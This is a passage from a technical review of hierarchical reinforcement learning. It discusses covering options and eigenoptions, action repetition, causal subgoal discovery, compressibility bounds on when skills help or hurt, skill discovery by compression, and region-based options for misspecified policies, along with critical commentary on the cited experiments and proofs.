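- In the second, it built its options from 100 random trajectories, which amounted to 100,000 steps in the larger maze.
- In the third, it had no prior experience and added four options at regular intervals while it learned, up to a total of 32.

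In the first two settings, covering options did at least as well as the other methods for finding options without reward. In the third, learners with options beat the learner with only primitive actions. In the larger maze, only the learners with options found the goal, and they found it reliably. Adding more options kept helping, but by less each time.

All the learners used Q-learning without an exploration bonus. The results show that covering options can help a learner that explores almost blindly, but the test included no flat learner that explored well.

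### Eigenoptions

Covering options build on eigenoptions, which Machado, Bellemare and Bowling introduced in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An eigenoption also comes from an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, but the learner can start it almost anywhere. The learner earns an artificial reward for every move to a state with a higher number, and the option stops when no move would raise the number. In the corridor, the first eigenvector rises steadily from one end to the other, so its option leads to the right-hand end. Reversing the signs gives an option that leads to the left-hand end. Later eigenvectors have more peaks and produce options that lead to places in between.

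The 2017 experiments used a grid with the start in one corner and the only reward in the opposite corner. The learner chose randomly among primitive actions and eigenoptions while collecting data, but the policy it learned used only primitive actions. In most cases, the options improved performance, purely by changing where the learner went. The exceptions came when the learner had only a few options. The corridor suggests why, since a learner with just two options, one to each end, would rarely take more than a few single steps before an option carried it back to an end.

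A program can compute many eigenoptions at once from a single set of eigenvectors. But covering options come in pairs, and the program must update its representation of the graph before it can find the next pair, as *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) explains. In the four-room grid, eight eigenoptions reduced the cover time to 696, almost as low as covering options did. To simplify the comparison, Jinnai and colleagues had restricted each eigenoption to one starting state.

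### Needing the map that exploration should find

The algorithm needs the complete graph of states, but a learner that already has it hardly needs to explore. Jinnai and colleagues argue that assuming the graph is available is reasonable when a learner faces many tasks in the same environment. As with ready-made options, though, a flat learner could also keep the graph.

A stronger reply is that a partial map can be enough. The learner wanders, builds options from what it has seen, uses them to get further, and then builds better ones. After a few episodes in the corridor, it might know the first six states and have an option leading to the sixth. It could then begin each new episode by taking that option and wander from the edge of what it knows, instead of using up its steps near the start. If it always returned to the edge after a step back, it would reach a new state every three steps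 on average and cover the corridor in about 58 steps.

The third setting in the 2019 experiments worked this way, and later work has extended the approach. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) uses neural networks in place of a table of states. It reports faster learning from reward than methods without such options, even after counting the initial effort of finding them. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, use eigenoptions to build features that predict which states a learner will visit. They report that these features also guide exploration in large, randomly generated mazes where existing strategies become impractical.

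These results answer the objection that the method is circular, but they don't show whether a learner needs options to benefit. A flat learner that gets a bonus for rarely tried actions also goes to the edge of the known region and explores from there.

### Repeating an action

Another objection is that much of the gain may come from persistence alone. Dabney and colleagues changed ε-greedy exploration only by having the learner repeat each random action n times, where n is drawn at random with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of the random actions therefore last one step, but about 6% last ten steps or more.

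A learner that starts at one end of the corridor and picks a new random action at every step has a one in a million chance of going right 20 times in a row. If it repeats its actions under the new rule, a single random choice has about a one in 64 chance of carrying it all the way.

The runs need to vary in length. In a chain where larger rewards lay further away, short runs rarely reached them. When run lengths were chosen uniformly over a very long range, the learner kept exploring and seldom used what it had learned. Dabney and colleagues chose a distribution with many short runs and a few very long ones, similar to those in models of how animals search for food.

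The method technically uses options, since each run is a macroaction with its own length. But it never learns when to use them, and the policy it improves is flat. Dabney and colleagues found that it learned faster than ordinary ε-greedy on four small sparse-reward problems, including a 23 × 23 grid.

They also tested it on 57 Atari games with two learning programs from 2018 and 2019, Rainbow and R2D2. The scores are old, but the comparison isolates the effect of repetition. Adding repetition reduced R2D2's average shortfall below human performance from 10.2% to 7.7%, where games in which the program matched or beat humans count as zero. A version of R2D2 with a bonus for unfamiliar images had a shortfall of 15.1%. Such bonuses often did better on the games that are hardest to explore, but they lowered scores on many of the others.

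Repeating an action helps only if the action has much the same effect everywhere. DeepSea, one of the small problems, rewards a single sequence of actions. When the researchers randomly swapped the effects of its two actions in each state, repetition lost its advantage over ε-greedy. In the maze, the benefit depends on where the doors are. If all the doors between side-by-side rooms are in the same row, one long run to the right can cross several rooms. If each door is at a random position in its wall, a run usually ends at the next wall, and the learner needs something like a door option, which can turn corners.

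Dabney and colleagues' results suggest that some of the exploration benefit Nachum and colleagues found in hierarchies does not require a high-level policy.

### Subgoals with prerequisites

Cover time counts every state equally. But in many tasks the learner has to do things in a certain order, and if it knew the order, it would know what to ignore. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a craftsman who is rewarded only for making a pickaxe, which takes wood and stone. Random actions rarely produce a pickaxe, because the craftsman must collect both materials before crafting.

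They represent such a task as a causal graph, with a node for each subgoal and arrows to each subgoal from its prerequisites. An AND subgoal, such as the pickaxe, requires all its prerequisites, while an OR subgoal requires only one, just as a learner can enter a room by any of its doors. Once the learner has achieved a subgoal, it stays achieved.

The learner does not know the arrows at the start. It first learns the subgoals that have no prerequisites, such as collecting wood. Then it repeats a cycle:

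1. It picks a subgoal it has already mastered and adds it to a set of subgoals to achieve on purpose.
2. It plays many episodes in which it achieves the subgoals in the set and also acts at random.
3. From the results, it estimates which new subgoals have become possible.
4. It practises those until it has mastered them.

With only stone in the set, the craftsman never makes a pickaxe. Once wood is added, the craftsman starts making them, and the learner infers that a pickaxe requires both materials.

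The amount of exploration needed depends on which subgoal the learner picks in step 1. Under a random strategy, the learner picks any subgoal it has mastered. Under a targeted strategy, it picks the one with the largest estimated causal effect on the final goal, meaning how much achieving that subgoal raises the probability of reaching the final goal. Another targeted strategy is to look for the path to the final goal that needs the least exploration, which suits tasks made up of OR subgoals.

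### What targeting saves

Khorasani and colleagues measure cost by the number of steps the learner takes in the environment. Their bounds for n subgoals are:

| Shape of the causal graph | Targeted strategy, at most | Random strategy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in which each subgoal leads to b others | b log² n | b n² |
| Random graph, with density set by c between 0 and 1 | n^(4/3 + 2c/3) log n | n² |

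The figures are orders of magnitude, without constants. In the tree, every practice episode starts from nothing, so the learner has to achieve every subgoal in its set again before trying anything new. The time per cycle therefore grows with the size of the set, and the total time grows with the square of the final size. A targeted learner adds only the subgoals on the path to the goal, about log n of them, while a random learner may add most of the tree.

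In a tree of 1,093 subgoals, where each leads to three others and the goal is six levels below the root, the targeted learner adds seven subgoals and needs 35 units of effort by the formula. The random learner needs at least 89,000 on average, about 2,500 times as much.

The published proof for the random strategy in trees appears to contain an error. For a goal six levels down, the proof bounds the chance that the learner has already picked the goal at one in 16, however many subgoals the learner has picked. But a learner that has picked nearly all of them has almost certainly picked the goal too. The conclusion still holds if the tree is complete and the goal is on its lowest level, because a random learner is then no more likely to pick the goal early than any other subgoal on that level. The figure of 89,000 relies on this argument. If the goal is close to the root, the amount of exploration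 needed can grow much more slowly than n².

In random graphs, the targeted strategy gains most when there are few arrows. With c = 0.1, its bound grows roughly as n^1.4. With c = 0.9, the exponent is 1.93, and a logarithmic factor keeps the bound above n² until about 10²⁷ subgoals. The bound is probably loose, since targeted strategies outperformed the random one at every density tested in simulation.

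The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The learner must identify newly possible subgoals without error, master each of them by practising, and estimate a positive causal effect for every subgoal that leads to the goal, however indirectly. It is hard to see how a learner that has only ever collected wood could estimate the effect of subgoals six levels further on, since it has no data on them. The last assumption gives the learner much of the information that exploration is supposed to provide.

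The experiments fit this reading. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with reward only for the final item, the targeted learner reached a 50% success rate after 33.7 minutes of computing and the random version after 38.1 minutes, so targeting saved only about a tenth of the time. The best earlier hierarchical method took 133.8 minutes, even though the researchers had removed the useless subgoals for it by hand. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the prerequisites and practising subgoals in order, which both versions do.

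The theorem compares two hierarchical learners and does not cover flat ones. The Minecraft test included PPO, a common flat method without an exploration bonus, which never made the final item. Khorasani and colleagues did not test a flat learner with a bonus for holding an item for the first time. That bonus would reward the learner for collecting wood and stone, and then for crafting, without anyone specifying the subgoals.

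## Compressible solutions: when skills help and when they hurt

A learner that adds skills to its primitive actions has more to choose from at every step. Some skills make up for this by shortening a long task, while others only add wrong choices. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) proposed in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* that the difference depends on a property of the task, the compressibility of its solutions. Skills can shorten every solution if they capture short sequences of moves that turn up in the solutions from many starting points, but not if the solutions look like random strings of moves.

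The analysis covers deterministic problems with one goal, where the only reward comes from reaching that goal. A solution to a state is any sequence of actions that leads from it to the goal. A skill gives a sequence of actions for each state, so a door option counts as a skill. The learner always keeps its primitive actions alongside its skills.

### Two measures of difficulty

The learning difficulty of a problem is

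|A| × E[ d(s) ]

where |A| is the number of actions, d(s) is the length of the shortest solution from state s, and E is the average over the states where an episode can start.

Li and colleagues start from value iteration, which needs d sweeps to reach a state d moves from the goal. They assume that a learner without a model of the environment needs a full round of experience, covering all states and actions, for each sweep. The total experience it needs is then proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the length of the solution. They leave out the number of states because adding skills doesn't change it.

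In the maze, the learning difficulty is 4 × 98 = 392 if the shortest route has 98 moves. Adding four door options and an option for the goal cell raises the number of actions from four to nine but shortens the route to 19 decisions, so the difficulty falls to 9 × 19 = 171.

The assumption about rounds of experience suits Q-learning, which passes values back one step at a time. A learner that keeps a map can run many sweeps over the data it already has, so a longer solution takes more computation but not necessarily more experience. The measure also leaves out a benefit from the earlier sections, where a learner that always finished its options had to choose in only 360 of the 2,500 cells.

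The exploration difficulty is

E[ −log q(s) ]

where q(s) is the probability that a learner choosing at random reaches the goal from s before the episode ends. Such a learner needs 1/q(s) episodes on average for its first success. A plain average of 1/q(s) would let the hardest states dominate, although a learner that has solved the easy states often finds the hard ones easier. Averaging the logarithms gives the hardest states less weight, and it usually predicted the results of the experiments better. To simplify the algebra, the episode ends with a small probability δ before each step instead of after a fixed number of steps.

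We can apply these measures to the 20-press lock, assuming that a wrong press ends the attempt and ignoring δ. Random presses succeed with probability 1/4^20, so the exploration difficulty is 40 with a base-2 logarithm. Adding the four right skills gives eight choices, and a learner that picks at random has about a 1 in 8^4 chance of choosing the four skills in order. The exploration difficulty falls to about 12, and the learning difficulty falls from 4 × 20 = 80 to 8 × 4 = 32.

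### How random the solutions look

Incompressibility compares the information in the solutions with the space they take up. If there are many possible starting states, it is roughly

H(p) / ( E[ d(s) ] × log |A| )

Here p gives the probability of each starting state, and H(p) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to name the state where an episode starts. The denominator is the average number of bits needed to write down a shortest solution one action at a time. The exact definition also allows for marking where each solution ends:

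IC = max over ε of [ H(p) − log((1 − ε)/ε) ] / [ E[ d(s) ] × log(|A|/(1 − ε)) ]

where ε, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the code assigns to a solution ending after each action.

The result lies between 0 and 1 if no sequence of actions solves two different states. Li and colleagues call such problems solution-separable. A solution then identifies the state it starts from, so writing it down takes at least H(p) bits on average. If the shortest solutions take only slightly more bits than that, their moves contain little redundancy and the incompressibility is close to 1. If they take many more, they contain patterns that skills could shorten.

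Rubik's cube is solution-separable because every move is reversible, but a room with walls is not. In an empty 5 × 5 room, four moves right and four moves down lead to the bottom right corner from any cell, because moves into a wall do nothing. One macroaction can therefore work from all 25 cells, which makes macroactions more useful than they could be on the cube.

The incompressibility of the maze depends on where episodes start. If they always start in the same cell, identifying that cell takes no bits, and the incompressibility is close to 0. If they can start in any of the 2,500 cells, identifying the starting cell takes 11.3 bits. The average shortest route has at least 49 moves and takes at least 98 bits to write, so the incompressibility is at most about 0.1.

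### What an extra action costs

For macroactions in a solution-separable problem, Li and colleagues proved that

(learning difficulty with skills) / (learning difficulty without) ≥ IC × ( |A₊| / log |A₊| ) / ( |A| / log |A| )

where |A₊| counts the primitive actions and the skills together.

The proof treats solutions as messages. Rewriting solutions with macroactions shortens them but keeps different solutions distinct, so they still carry H(p) bits on average. Each choice among |A₊| actions carries at most log |A₊| bits, which limits how short the solutions can get. Suppose that solutions average 20 moves with four actions and look completely random, so that each carries 40 bits. Adding 12 macroactions gives 16 choices of 4 bits each, so solutions still need at least 10 decisions on average. The learning difficulty therefore rises from 4 × 20 = 80 to at least 16 × 10 = 160.

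If the solutions are random enough, no set of macroactions can make up for its cost. This holds whenever

1 − IC ≤ ( 1 − 1/ln |A| ) / ( |A| + 1 )

With four actions, every set of macroactions raises the learning difficulty when incompressibility is above about 0.944.

None of the problems in the experiments comes close to this threshold. The highest incompressibility is 0.81, for a 2×2 Rubik's cube with three actions, and the threshold for three actions is 0.978. Even so, the bound implies that on the cube a single macroaction can lower the learning difficulty by at most 15%, three can lower it by at most 1%, and any set of four or more must raise it.

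Skills that react to the state can reduce the learning difficulty further. For example, "leave by the east door" can be the first step of the same solution from all 25 cells of a room. The general theorem therefore replaces H(p) with the entropy of the solutions after rewriting, which falls when many states share a solution. In the extreme case, one skill that solves every state reduces the learning difficulty to |A| + 1.

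Another theorem measures a skill's flexibility by E, the number of different action sequences it can produce. In the lower bound, log(|A| × E) roughly replaces log |A| in the incompressibility. A door option that can follow 25 different paths has E = 25, which makes the bound about 3.3 times lower than for macroactions, which have E = 1.

All these results are lower bounds. High incompressibility rules out large gains, but low incompressibility doesn't guarantee that any particular set of skills helps.

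### Why exploration can escape the cost

The bound on exploration difficulty has a different form:

exploration difficulty with skills ≥ H(p) − log( D × (1 − δ)/δ )

The solution density D is the probability that a random action sequence of random length solves a given state, summed over all states. In a solution-separable problem, each sequence solves at most one state, so D is at most 1, even with macroactions. If there are many likely starting states, this limited probability is split among them, and random exploration is hard however the learner splits it. Skills that react to the state can raise D, because one sequence of skills can solve many states.

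For macroactions, the ratio of the new exploration difficulty to the old one is at least the incompressibility, calculated with ε = δ. This bound has no extra factor for the number of actions. A learner has to find out the value of every action, so each extra action requires more experience. During random exploration, it only needs to find one good sequence, and extra actions make this more likely if enough of them lead towards the goal.

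Li and colleagues proved that in some highly incompressible problems, some skills lower the exploration difficulty but raise the learning difficulty. They conclude that skills are better suited to improving exploration than to improving learning from experience. This fits the experiments by Nachum and colleagues, who attributed most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration.

However, the proof adds a very large number of artificial skills. In each state, some lead straight to the goal and the rest do nothing, in a proportion that depends on how often episodes start there. Constructing these skills requires already knowing a solution from every state, so the learner would have nothing left to explore.

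### When macroactions always harm exploration

In a simple example, a lock has four buttons and displays its two-press code. All 16 codes are equally likely, and a wrong or extra press ends the attempt. A learner that ignores the display and presses buttons at random opens the lock with probability 1/16, whatever the code.

Adding a macroaction that presses the first button twice gives the learner five actions to choose from, so its chance falls to 1/25, or 4%, for 15 of the codes. For the code that the macroaction matches, its chance rises to 24%. The average chance falls to 5.25%, and the exploration difficulty rises from 4 bits to about 4.5.

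Li and colleagues proved that every set of macroactions harms exploration in problems like this one. Besides being solution-separable, the problem must meet three conditions:

- Every sequence of actions solves some state.
- All solutions to the same state have the same length.
- Among states whose solutions have the same length, the probability of starting in a state is proportional to its number of solutions.

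The exploration difficulty then rises by at least

( |A| / |A₊| ) × ( 1 − |A| / |A₊| )

in natural logarithms, when δ is 0. With four actions and one macroaction the increase is at least 0.16, which lowers the geometric mean of the success probabilities by at least 15%.

Another theorem allows for solutions of different lengths and small departures from these conditions. It requires the probability of starting in each state to be almost the same as the probability that a random action sequence solves it. With four actions and δ = 0.02, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions can be at most about two millionths. The theorems prove that any choice of macroactions can be harmful, but hardly any practical task would meet that requirement, so a designer could rarely use the theorems to rule macroactions out.

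### Four problems, 32 sets of actions

To check that the two measures reflect how much experience real learners need, Li and colleagues tested them on four problems:

- CliffWalking is a 4 × 12 grid with one starting cell, 13 moves from the goal. Stepping off the cliff sends the learner back to the start.
- CompILE2 is a 10 × 10 grid with walls, where the learner has to pick up two objects in the right order.
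- The 8-puzzle is a 3 × 3 sliding puzzle with eight tiles.
- The 2×2 Rubik's cube allows clockwise quarter turns of three faces.

Each problem had 32 sets of actions, one with only primitive actions and 31 with added macroactions. Of these 31, one came from an existing algorithm, five were variations on it and 25 were generated at random. In CliffWalking, the number of steps needed varied by a factor of about ten million across the sets, because some random macroactions moved the learner left or down while others moved it towards the goal.

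They ran four learning algorithms: Q-learning, a version of value iteration that learns from experience, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They then combined the measures into one number:

λ × (learning difficulty) + (1 − λ) × exp(exploration difficulty)

The correlation between the logarithm of this number and the logarithm of the steps needed ranged from 0.40, for Q-learning on the 8-puzzle, to 0.95. Most values were around 0.7 or higher.

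The measures therefore predict much of how different macroactions affect these learners. But the researchers chose the weight λ to maximize each correlation, so the fit would probably be somewhat worse on new data. They also left out every run that failed to learn within 100 million steps, which may have removed some of the most harmful sets of macroactions. All four algorithms explored by choosing actions with some randomness, as the exploration measure assumes, so the results may not carry over to a flat learner that seeks out untried actions.

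For each problem, they also compared the best of the 31 sets of macroactions with the primitive actions alone. The best set generally helped more on problems with lower incompressibility, as the theory predicts.

### Learned options

The theory of incompressibility is mainly about macroactions, but Li and colleagues also tested options that the program LOVE learned from recorded trajectories (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Options via Compression*). The last column of the table divides the steps needed with these options by the steps needed without them, so smaller numbers mean larger gains.

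| Problem | Possible starting states | Incompressibility | Steps with options ÷ steps without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 1 | 0 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2 | 59 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 181,439 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 3,674,159 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Options cut the experience needed by a factor of about 140,000 in CliffWalking and 4,300 in CompILE2, but only by 36% on the 8-puzzle and 27% on the cube. The order of these reductions matches the theory. The published formula gives CliffWalking an incompressibility of 1/13 (about 0.08) instead of the 0 that the paper lists, but this doesn't change the order.

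The gain in CliffWalking is much less impressive than it looks. The problem has one starting state, so an option can solve it by replaying a recorded solution. The flat learner was also poor. A ratio of 0.000007 means that it needed more than 100,000 steps on a grid with fewer than 200 cell-action pairs. A learner that systematically tried every pair would finish in a few thousand steps.

The gains on the two puzzles may not be real. The researchers set a run's ratio to 1 whenever options did not reduce the experience needed. This hides any harm from options, and if options made no difference on average but results varied by chance, the average ratio would still be below 1. The standard errors over five runs are 0.19 for the 8-puzzle and 0.17 for the cube, too large to show which puzzle benefits more.

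Four problems are also too few to separate the effect of incompressibility from other differences between them. The number of possible starting states, which ranges from one to several million, rises in the same order as incompressibility, and almost any theory would predict that a problem with more starting states is harder to cover with a few options. Longer versions of CompILE2, with three or more objects to collect, might have shown larger gains, but the researchers left them out because the learner never found the reward without suitable skills.

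The proofs assume that actions always have their intended effect. In an appendix, Li and colleagues extend the main bounds to unreliable actions by considering several short sequences instead of only the shortest solution. They call this extension preliminary. It still treats each solution as a fixed list of moves, so it doesn't capture the best reason to use options when actions are unreliable, which is that options can correct for a move that goes wrong.

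### Finding skills by compression

If skills are useful because solutions are compressible, a program could look for the skills that compress known solutions best. Klissarov and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Thrun and Schwartz for this idea. The idea applies the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description.

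Li, Poesia and colleagues (2022), in *LEMMA*, presented an algorithm that adds macroactions one at a time, each time picking the one that most reduces

(number of decisions in the known solutions) × log(number of actions and skills)

It stops when no candidate lowers the total. The formula is based on the probability that a learner choosing at random would reproduce the known solutions, which is close to the reasoning behind exploration difficulty. On the lock, the total is 20 × 2 = 40 bits without skills and 4 × 3 = 12 bits with the four right ones.

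In tests on solving equations step by step, learned macroactions raised the success rate from 92% to 99.5%, and from 45.5% to 60% on harder equations that the program had not trained on. LEMMA also supplied the first macroaction set for each of the four problems above, though it found no macroaction worth adding for the cube.

LOVE minimises a similar quantity, the average number of skills per trajectory times the entropy of the skills. The entropy is the average number of bits needed to name a skill when common skills get shorter codes. This objective addresses a problem with methods that judge skills only by how well they reproduce the recorded trajectories. One skill per trajectory reproduces them perfectly, and so does one skill per primitive action. LOVE penalises both, because the first needs many different skills and the second needs many skills per trajectory.

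Jiang and colleagues gave LOVE 2,000 recorded solutions in which the learner collected three objects in a grid. LOVE found skills that each walk to an object and pick it up, while the skills from two earlier methods mostly started and stopped in the wrong places. On a new task with five objects and a reward only at the end, only the learner with LOVE's skills achieved high returns. The others earned nothing, including flat learners with and without training on the recorded solutions.

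Li and colleagues derived LOVE's and LEMMA's formulas from their own theory. Under some approximations, choosing skills to minimise the incompressibility in the general bound gives LOVE's formula when the number of skills is fixed. LEMMA's formula comes from choosing skills that make the new problem as incompressible as possible, which leaves little for further skills to capture.

Neither formula counts the bits needed to describe the skills themselves. A macroaction containing all 20 presses reduces the lock's total to log 5, or 2.3 bits, but it is useless on any other lock. LEMMA did the equivalent in CliffWalking, where its only macroaction was the whole 13-move route. Storing the 20 presses takes 40 bits, so once those are counted, the lock macroaction saves nothing for one lock and helps only if the same code returns.

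Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, include this cost. They train language-model agents on text-based tasks and label each action with one of a few types, such as exploring or picking something up. After each batch, a program builds a dictionary of phrases that recur in the successful attempts, adding a phrase only if it shortens the total description. A successful agent then loses a little reward for each phrase needed to describe what it did.

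On a cooking game, this training raised the success rate from 75% to 82%. Penalising every action equally lowered it to 64%, mostly because agents burned food that was already cooked. On unfamiliar household tasks, the two penalties gave success rates of 93% and 92%, against 80% for ordinary training. The two penalties differed by only two of the 134 test scenes.

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and relied on hand-written rules for labelling actions. The agent remains a flat policy that never chooses a phrase as an action, and the dictionary only affects which solutions it learns to prefer.

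### Extra choices in practice

Evidence that skills can hurt is much older than the theory. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) questioned how options improve learning, and they warned in their presentation of the work that options can make it worse. They also pointed out that the computation used to build an option's policy could improve a flat learner's value estimates directly, so they recommended comparing options with a flat learner that replays its stored experience.

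Hosu, Rebedea and Pascanu (2025), in *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions*, measured the harm from macro-actions on Atari games. They gave Rainbow, a flat agent, the 32 sequences of three to eight actions that occurred most often in recordings of human players. Its scores on five games fell by 19% to 43%. With 1,024 macro-actions, they fell by 77% to 97%.

Their explanation is that a learner that makes N decisions with f choices at each faces up to f^N possible sequences, and macroactions lower N but raise f. With four primitive actions, adding 32 macroactions reduces the number of sequences only if N falls by a factor of at least 2.6. Adding 1,024 requires N to fall by a factor of five, which macroactions of three or four actions can't achieve even if the learner uses nothing else.

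Hosu and colleagues then changed the program so that it applies what it learns about one action to others with similar effects. This weakens the assumption that it must learn about every action separately, which underlies the learning difficulty. With 32 macroactions, the modified program beat plain Rainbow in all five games. With 1,024, it did worse than plain Rainbow in four games and tied in the fifth, so sharing raised the number of macroactions at which the harm appeared but did not remove it.

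Options that learn from reward can have the same drawback, although experiments may hide it. Option-critic, a 2017 method, learns several options together with a policy for choosing among them. It became known partly for working better with more options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, traced this gain to a fault in how the options learn. An option tends to settle on the first action that looks good in a state and never try another. As a result, a typical option chose a wrong action in about 60% of states. Adding options did not improve any single option, but with eight options, at least one was right in 96% of states.

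They also forced the learner to choose a new option at every step, so no option lasted longer than one action. The gain from extra options barely changed, which means longer-lasting actions were not its source.

Finally, they made the learner take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training. In a small grid of four rooms, this cut the average number of steps to the goal from 307 to 55 with one option, but raised it from 56 to 60 with eight. In a version where the learner lost a point for every step and took random actions throughout training, the average was 37 steps with one option and 85 with eight.

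## Policies too simple for the task: hierarchy as a repair for misspecification

Hierarchy may not only speed up learning but also help a learner whose policy is too simple to solve the task, however much experience it collects. *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) illustrates this with an S-shaped maze. The start is at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, so the route runs right, up, left, up and right again. The learner's policy can only move in a straight line, so it can't get past the first corner. Five such policies, one for each leg of the S, solve the maze.

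Some flat policy is optimal here, as in any fully observed problem, but this learner cannot represent it. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor call such a problem misspecified, because the chosen representation contains no acceptable policy. They say this can happen because the designer picked poor features or wanted few of them to avoid overfitting. On a robot, a useful feature may also need an expensive sensor or take too long to compute.

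### Solving one region at a time

Their algorithm, IHOMP, needs a division of the states into m regions. It creates one option per region, which runs whenever the learner is in that region and stops when the learner leaves. The options can start out arbitrary. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It estimates the value of every state under the current set of options.
2. It picks one region and turns it into a small problem of its own. The problem ends when the learner leaves the region, and the learner then receives the current value of the state just outside.
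3. It solves this small problem with any ordinary reinforcement learning method and replaces the region's old option with the result.
4. It updates the values, moves on to the next region, and repeats the whole cycle K times.

Each option learns which exit is worth taking from the value it receives at the border. The algorithm changes one option at a time because the border values would be unreliable if the neighbouring options were changing too.

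Suppose that each leg of the S takes ten moves, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.95. At first only the fifth region's option can learn, because that region contains the goal. Once that option works, the value at the region's entrance is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The fourth region's option then receives this value as its reward for leaving by the right exit, so it can learn too, and the value at the fourth region's entrance becomes 0.36. The options for the third, second and first regions then learn in that order, and the values at those regions' entrances become 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08.

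If the algorithm updates the regions in order from the start, the reward moves back one region per cycle, and solving the maze takes five cycles. It takes only one cycle if the algorithm starts with the goal's region.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on the misspecification error η. For each region, compare the learned option with the best possible policy for that region's small problem, which may be far more complex than the learner can represent. The largest shortfall in value, over all states and all regions, is η. If K is at least log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ, the value of the final policy falls short of the best possible by at most

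mη/(1 − γ)² + ε

in any state. The proof has three parts, which Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2015), in *Bootstrapping Skills*, had written out in full for an earlier version of the algorithm.

The first part bounds the effect of replacing a single option. Inside that option's region, the gap to the best policy shrinks by a factor of γ, because the new option is nearly the best response to the border values and any error in those values is at least one step away. Elsewhere the gap can grow, because the new option may be worse than the old one by up to η each time the learner passes through the region. Over repeated passes, the discounted losses add up to at most η/(1 − γ).

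The second part goes through all m regions in turn. After a full cycle, the gap has shrunk by a factor of γ in every state, but the m replacements may have added as much as mη/(1 − γ) to it. The third part repeats the cycle until what remains of the initial gap, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) because rewards lie between 0 and 1, is ε. The losses added over all the cycles sum to the first term of the bound.

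With five regions and γ = 0.95, the bound multiplies η by 5 × 400 = 2,000. No policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the bound is informative only if η is below 0.01. In the S-shaped maze, where the only reward is 1, η must be below 0.0005. One wasted step next to the goal lowers a value from 0.95 to 0.90, and the theorem's bound for this loss is about 95. In the room maze, with 100 regions and γ = 0.995, the factor is four million.

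A simpler argument gives a much smaller bound on the loss if the options have stopped changing. Each option is then within η of the best way to the next region, given that region's current value. If the best route crosses five regions once each, the loss is at most 5η. The larger factor allows for an imperfect solver that keeps replacing options with slightly worse ones.

The guarantee also assumes exact value estimates. If they are off by up to ν, η becomes η + ν, with the same factor of 2,000 in front. (Noise in value estimates is also the basis of a separate argument for hierarchy.)

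The theorem also requires many cycles. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, K must be at least 104. In the experiments, the algorithm usually needed one or two.

### Where to draw the borders

Smaller regions make each small problem easier, which lowers η, but they also raise m. Going from five regions to ten improves the bound only if η falls by more than half.

In the room maze, one region per room is too coarse for straight-line policies. If the best way out of a room is the east door, a policy that always moves right works only in the row with the door. From the other 20 cells the learner runs into a wall and stays there, so η is as large as the values. Three regions per room are enough. Cells above the door's row move down, cells below it move up, and cells in the row move right. The whole maze then needs at most 300 straight-line policies. With these regions, η is zero if moves always work and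 all cells of a room have the same best exit, and the number of regions no longer matters.

With one region per cell, η would be zero in any such maze. The 2,500 policies would each be a single direction, so together they would form a table of the best action in every cell.

Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor tried several grids on Puddle World, where a learner must reach a goal while avoiding two puddles. Every grid with more than one region had a much lower cost than the single policy. A 3 × 3 grid did better than a 4 × 4 grid, which they attribute to its borders suiting the puddles better. They found that in practice η matters more than m.

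A designer may not know where to put the borders between regions. In a test with two rooms, the researchers deliberately placed them badly. One option had learned to move right and the other to move up, and the learner got stuck behind the wall between the rooms as soon as it entered the second region.

To fix this, they let the learner abandon an option early. It estimates the value of running each option from each state and switches when

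(value of continuing) < (value of the best option) − ρ

where ρ is a margin that prevents switches for tiny gains. With this rule the learner reached the goal. It ran the "right" option on both sides of the wall, so it had also found a second use for it. They prove that early stopping cannot make the result worse than it was with the original borders.

Reuse can also reduce the number of options needed. On a 4 × 4 grid in Puddle World, *Bootstrapping Skills* reports that many of the 16 learned options pointed the same way, and that five would have been enough.

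*Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) introduces a method that learns the borders and the options together. K straight lines divide the state space into up to 2^K regions. Policy gradient adjusts the parameters of both the lines and the options in whatever direction increases the average reward. The method needs no initial borders, but its guarantee is weaker. It ends at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, which may be far from the best one.

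### Experiments with deliberately weak policies

In the IHOMP experiments, the learner was given a representation too weak for the task and trained one policy with that representation per region. In the first three problems below, a policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in every state. In the two pinball problems, where the learner steers a ball around obstacles, the policy's five inputs are the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and a constant. The results for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and for the pinball maze are from *Bootstrapping Skills*.

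| Problem | Regions | Result with one policy per region |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 4 | Close to optimal after one cycle |
| Puddle World | 4 | Close to optimal after two cycles |
| Minecraft dungeon | 2 | Close to optimal |
| Pinball maze | 4 | Close to optimal |
| Standard pinball | 12 | Solves the task, but below optimal |

A single policy did badly on all five tasks. In Puddle World, it could only go straight through the puddles, and in the dungeon it could not get around a barrier. The researchers blame the weaker result on standard pinball partly on the obstacles, which deflect the ball in complicated ways, and partly on where they drew the borders.

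### The region as a feature

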